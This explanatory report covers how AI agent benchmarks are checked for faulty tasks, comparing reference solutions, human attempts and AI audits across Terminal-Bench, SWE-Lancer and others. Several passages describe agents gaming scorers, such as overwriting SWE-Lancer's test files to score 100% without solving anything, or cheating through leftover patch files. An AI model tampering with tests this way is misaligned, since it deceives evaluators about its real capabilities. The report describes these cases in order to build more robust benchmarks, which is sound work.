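*τ-Emotion-Bench*, published in October 2026, has 580 tasks in ten areas, including airlines, banking and telehealth, with simulated customers who can be angry, anxious or impatient. The developers required each task to have a clear goal, provide enough information, follow the company's rules and include a reference trajectory (a recorded sequence of steps that completes the task). People then checked every task against these criteria and found 101 that needed correction.

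Humans completed some tasks that every model had failed, so those tasks were possible, and the models didn't fail them because of a missing tool or record. The other tasks that every model failed may still be impossible.

Human testers find impossible tasks much faster by attempting the tasks that every model fails than by attempting a random selection. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 15 are impossible, and every model fails the same 60 tasks, including those 15. A random sample of 60 tasks would include only 1.8 of the impossible ones on average, while the 60 that every model fails would include all 15.

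Human testers of customer-service tasks should face the same simulated customer as the agents, because succeeding with a patient customer doesn't show that the task is possible with one who leaves early. In τ-Emotion-Bench, an AI model plays the customer, and a dissatisfied customer can end the conversation. The agent then fails even if it could have finished the job. Changing the customer model has a large effect on scores. The best agent averaged 78.6% with one simulated customer, while the best result with another was 55.9%.

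If human testers check only the tasks that every model fails, they miss every fault that lets at least one model pass. They would never see the τ-bench tasks that reward doing nothing, or most ambiguous tasks. If each run has only a one in ten chance of following the reading that the scorer accepts, 30 independent runs will still produce at least one pass 96% of the time. The task then looks solvable, even though the scorer rejected reasonable work in most of the runs.

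Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking at unusual patterns. If agents keep failing tasks that should be easy, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. Developers could have people attempt some of the supposedly easy tasks, even if a model has occasionally passed them. For the hard tasks, it would be more useful to have people watch the agents' successful runs.

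## Reference solutions and AI audits as alternatives to human attempts

Most benchmark developers run a reference solution instead of paying people to attempt every task, and increasingly they also have AI models look for faults. Both methods cost far less than a human attempt, but neither has someone new to the task attempt it under the same conditions as the agent.

### What a passing reference solution proves

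To check a task this way, developers start a fresh copy of the environment, run the reference solution in place of an agent, and then run the scorer. *Task Criteria*, guidelines for Terminal-Bench tasks from Abundant AI, a contributing company, adds a second run in which the agent does nothing. That run should fail, because if it passed, the tests would be giving full marks for no work.

If both runs go as expected, the environment contains what the solution needs, and the scorer accepts at least one answer and rejects an empty one. The runs don't show whether someone without the author's knowledge could find an acceptable answer from the instructions.

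In one Terminal-Bench task, install-windows-3.11, the agent has to run an old version of Windows inside QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. The tests look for QEMU's monitor socket, a channel for sending it commands, at one particular path. The instructions didn't give that path, a fault that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) list in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* among those the maintainers later fixed. A solution written by someone who knows the path passes, but a newcomer could install Windows correctly and still fail by putting the socket somewhere else.

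Bercovich (2026), who contributed the task and also reviews tasks for the benchmark, has since warned about this kind of fault. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* advises that a reference solution should run commands that reveal the problem before fixing it, as an agent would. A solution that goes straight to the answer may depend on something only the author knows. Even an experienced author can overlook this, so someone else has to check for it.

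A reference solution proves even less when it also produces the expected answer. ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks, and its scorers compare an agent's output with the reference program's. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a task whose instructions name the file ecg_1000hz.csv, while the reference program reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. The program matches its own output whichever file it reads, but anyone who follows the instructions will analyse different data from the data used to produce the expected answer. Several rounds of human review had missed the error.

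*DataSpace* (2026), another data-analysis benchmark, has a stricter procedure. Reviewers solve each task without seeing the reference result or one another's answers, and record how they interpreted details such as units and duplicates. They submit their answers before comparing them with the reference. A task passes only if every reviewer finds that the two match. This tests the instructions as well as the reference, but it requires a full human attempt from each reviewer.

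In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to verify both the correct answers and the task set-up. They also recommend an oracle solver, a reference solution that runs automatically, and inspecting unusual results in pilot runs, which can reveal faults the solver misses.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 before and after release

Terminal-Bench relied on volunteers for its tasks. Under the rules in its *Contributing*, each accepted task earned two points, and six points made a contributor eligible for co-authorship of the paper. A task needed a description, an environment, a solution and tests. Contributors had to write the description and solution themselves, but could use AI for the other files if they checked the result. The three main ways to earn points did not include attempting someone else's task.

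Terminal-Bench 2.0, released in November 2025, has 89 tasks. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, describe "substantial manual and LM-assisted verification" of the tasks, partly in response to faults in version 1.0. One earlier task involved downloading a YouTube video, and changes to YouTube's anti-bot protections could break a solution that had worked the day before. The developers also tested the new tasks for exploits.

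Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe an audit that combined these reports with AI analysis and maintainers' decisions. It led to repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks (31%), which the maintainers released as version 2.1. Some tasks had more than one type of fault:

| Fault | Tasks | Does rerunning the reference solution reveal it? |
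|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | Usually not, because the solution already meets the tests |
| Something outside the task changed | 12 | Yes, if the change breaks the solution or the tests |
| Too little time, memory or other resources | 8 | Only if the solution itself reaches the limit |

In a task about speeding up a database query, the tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't mention this. Another task's reference solution broke when a public protein database changed how it reported certain residues. A third task depended on a live YouTube link, even though YouTube had already caused trouble in version 1.0.

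The resource faults arose because contributors had based the limits on their own usage. Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests need. This protects against small differences between machines, but a valid approach that needs twice as much memory as the reference solution could still fail.

Human attempts before release would probably have exposed many of the 16 mismatches, since a newcomer wouldn't have known the extra requirements. These attempts could not have caught later changes. Rerunning the reference solution regularly is a way to find those that takes little effort.

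The repairs raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, by about 12 percentage points. None of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested moved more than three places in the ranking. The faults therefore affected estimates of what agents can do more than comparisons between them.

Later versions of Terminal-Bench have a more demanding review. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench describes trial runs by a reference solution, by leading agents and by an agent that tries to cheat, along with reviews by experts in the task's field. Terminal-Bench reports that the maintainers still fixed 19 more tasks for version 4.0 and removed 8. They removed two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and the others for reasons such as having public solutions or being solvable by every recent model.

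### Loopholes that checks for solvability miss

Professional engineers had checked the tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, but an agent could still replace the test files in their password-protected archive and score 100% without resolving any task.

The engineers may have been careful, since tests can judge honest solutions correctly and still be open to tampering. Even with this loophole, the reference solution passes, an agent that does nothing fails, and an honest person gets the correct score. To find the loophole, someone has to try to cheat or ask which files the agent can change.

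Bercovich recommends running agents with instructions to hack each task and examining how they succeed. An audit that Bercovich co-wrote found that agents could exploit more than 15% of the tasks in five terminal benchmarks. Such testing can miss exploits. Terminal-Bench 2.0's developers tested for exploits before release, but patch files left over from the set-up still allowed agents to cheat on one task.

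Terminal-Bench 3.0 uses a safer design. It copies the agent's finished work to a separate container and scores it there, so an agent gains nothing by overwriting the tests in its own container.

### How an AI audit works

An AI auditor is an agent that examines tasks instead of solving them. In Wang and colleagues' system, one agent gathers the instructions, tests, environment files and reference solution. A second agent then compares them and reports any fault it suspects. Each report cites the relevant files, rates the fault's severity and suggests a repair.

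The auditor can work from these files alone or also read transcripts of agents' attempts. Transcripts help because they contain solutions that the author didn't write. If an agent followed the instructions and still failed the tests, the auditor can look for the requirement that caused the failure. Bercovich suggests turning the log of a failed attempt into an alternative solution script and stepping through it in the container.

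Buchanan and colleagues add an agent that rebuilds the task, runs the reference solution and challenges the auditor's conclusion. They found this necessary because, in pilot runs, the auditor alone did not reliably detect tasks that had broken since release. If the reference solution no longer passes, a rerun shows this definitively.

To decide whether a gap in the instructions counts as a fault, Wang and colleagues' auditor model predicts what would happen if five competent developers got the instructions without the tests. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task is faulty. This is an imagined human test run, since no developers actually attempt the task.

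Auditing a task from its files with Wang and colleagues' system cost about $0.60, which makes very large audits possible. They applied the system to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including many that don't involve agents, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks.

### How often AI auditors agree with people

Two measures describe an auditor's accuracy. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that it finds. Nobody has a complete list of the real faults, so researchers compare the reports with faults that people identified or repaired:

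| Auditor | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers fixed | 67% | 58% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | The 28 repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks | 71% | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 faults that experts corrected in BixBench, a biology benchmark | 63% | 50% |
| Tu and colleagues, best single model | The same 24 faults | 54% | 39% |
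| Tu and colleagues, five models combined | The same 24 faults | 83% | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues, like Tu and colleagues, counted a report only if it identified the same cause as the human correction. Buchanan and colleagues instead compared the tasks their system flagged with the 28 that maintainers repaired. Their result is probably too favourable, because the system helped select those 28 tasks.

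Their percentages imply that the system flagged 35 tasks, of which maintainers repaired 20, and missed 8 others that needed repair. So 57% of the flagged tasks were faulty, compared with 15% of the 54 unflagged ones. The flags can help people decide which tasks to check first, but they don't justify discarding every flagged task or trusting every unflagged one.

Precision may be higher than the table suggests, since an auditor can find real faults that people haven't fixed. Wang and colleagues manually checked 11 reports on tasks the maintainers hadn't repaired and judged 8 correct. In a sample from 12 benchmarks, they judged 73% of 56 reports of major faults correct. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had read transcripts, they judged 92% of 25 such reports correct.

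Recall is a bigger concern, especially when the auditor has no transcripts. Working only from the files, Wang and colleagues' auditor found major faults in 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 82. Even if all 21 were among those 82, the auditor would have found only 26% of them. The two teams may have defined serious faults differently, but the auditor found faults of any kind, major or minor, in only 57 tasks.

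Shi and colleagues also found that AI screening missed faults. A small AI model cut their 1,311 hardest candidate tasks to 307, and human reviewers then rejected roughly a third of those as broken. The rejected tasks included the four GAIA2 tasks in which the simulated events never happened, a fault that is easier to notice when running a task than when reading it.

AI auditors also catch faults that people miss. In one BixBench task, the reference program drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, a step the instructions don't mention. All five models that Tu and colleagues used noticed this, but the experts who revised the benchmark did not flag it. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know why a step makes sense may not notice that it is undocumented.

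Combining several auditors improves recall but produces more reports to check. The five models made 383 reports on 50 tasks, at a total cost of $14.38. Sorting the 272 reports that didn't match an expert correction took less than an hour, or at most about 13 seconds each. That is enough time to group reports by type, but not to test whether each one is right.

### Is it circular to have models check benchmarks?

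If an AI auditor and the agents tend to interpret instructions the same way, the audit can miss real faults or report false ones. For example, if most people misunderstand an instruction but models nearly always read it as the author intended, the auditor will rate it as clear, and a comparison between agents and people will favour the agents. If models all misread a clear instruction, an auditor that misreads it too may wrongly attribute the agents' failures to the tests.

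There is some evidence that the models share blind spots. On BixBench, 4 of the 24 faults were missed by all five models. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been about 1.2, based on each model's individual results. The numbers are small, and some faults are harder to spot, but Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern among human programmers.

Agreement between models doesn't rule out this problem. Auditors built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed closely about Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this shows the auditors are consistent but doesn't establish that they are correct.

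Memorised training data can distort an audit in either direction. A model trained on the original fix may not report that the task leaves out a required function name, because it has already learned the name. A model trained on complaints about a task may report a fault it would otherwise have missed, which makes its recall look better than it would be on a new benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues turned off web search when they measured accuracy, but that doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

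Having a person make the final decision is the usual answer to concerns about AI audits, and it works well against false alarms. Maintainers approved every repair in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and for version 4.0 they first decided whether each reported fault was real. But human review doesn't help with faults that the auditor never reports, and people who read the auditor's argument first may be too ready to accept it.

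People also don't always check the cases where models agree. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* accepted the two models' shared verdict on 46 of the 150 runs without human review.

A better safeguard is to have people attempt a random sample of the tasks that an AI auditor accepted. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit, a random sample of 20 unflagged tasks would have included about three of the eight faulty ones. Testers should not see the auditor's report, so that they rely on the task instructions alone.

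### Tasks too long or too hard for human attempts

Human attempts are most expensive for tasks that take specialists several days, which is why METR relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. Terminal-Bench asked for tasks of this length in its call for contributions to version 3.0, as well as work well beyond what current models can do. When such a task is new, the author's reference solution may be the only evidence that anyone can complete it.

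A later solution by an AI model can show that the task is possible without the author's help and, if the approach is different, that the scorer accepts more than one route. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that, after the repairs for version 2.1, at least one agent had solved every task.

A model's pass is evidence that a task is solvable only if someone checks how the model achieved it. The solution should pass again in a clean copy of the environment. A reviewer should read the transcript for signs that the model copied an answer or tampered with the scorer, and an expert should confirm that the result meets the task's requirements. A pass is stronger evidence if the model could not have seen the solution in training.

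Checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. Some Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks require a mathematical proof written for a proof checker such as Lean. The checker can verify every step even if no person could have found the proof in the time available. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the instructions.

Other results are harder to verify. Bercovich also wrote a task to install Windows XP without its graphical set-up screens, and found it difficult to tell whether an installation had worked. The final version required remote access to the screen so that a person could inspect it. Its tests searched the virtual disk for 12 Windows files and compared the login screen with reference images. The task took too long to run, and the maintainers left it out of the first official release.

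Even a genuine solution, like a human pass, doesn't prove that the instructions are clear, so developers should report how many runs they tried and examine the failed ones too.

### Comparing the methods

Automatic checks can screen tasks before people review them. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, orders its four review layers from least to most expensive, so human reviewers see only the tasks that pass the automatic checks. Reviewers rejected about 25% of the tasks they examined. *SkillsBench* (2026) runs each task's reference solution before maintainers review the task. It accepted 87 of 400 submissions.

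The costs below come from different benchmarks and give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Faults it catches well | Faults it often misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a reference solution | Missing software, tests that reject the known answer, later changes that break the task | Unstated requirements, tests that reject other valid solutions, loopholes | Computing time, once someone has written the solution |
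| Running an agent that does nothing or tries to cheat | Tests that reward no work, exposed answers, scorers open to tampering | Unclear instructions, tests that reject sound work | One or more agent runs per task |
| Human review | Unstated requirements, contradictions, tests that check too little | Broken environments, faults that look reasonable on paper, loopholes | About 27 minutes per review for SWE-bench Verified |
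| Human attempt | Broken environments, missing information, tests that reject a newcomer's valid solution | Ambiguities the tester resolves by luck, low-coverage tests, loopholes, later changes | A few minutes for simple web tasks, roughly $500 per success for METR's longer tasks, and far more for work lasting days |
| AI audit | Mismatches between instructions, tests and reference solution, especially with transcripts | Faults that appear only when the task runs, blind spots that models share | About $0.30 to $0.60 per task, plus human time to check the reports |
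| Checked model solution | Doubts about whether a very hard task is possible | Unclear instructions that the model guessed or remembered correctly | Agent runs plus an expert's time to check the work |
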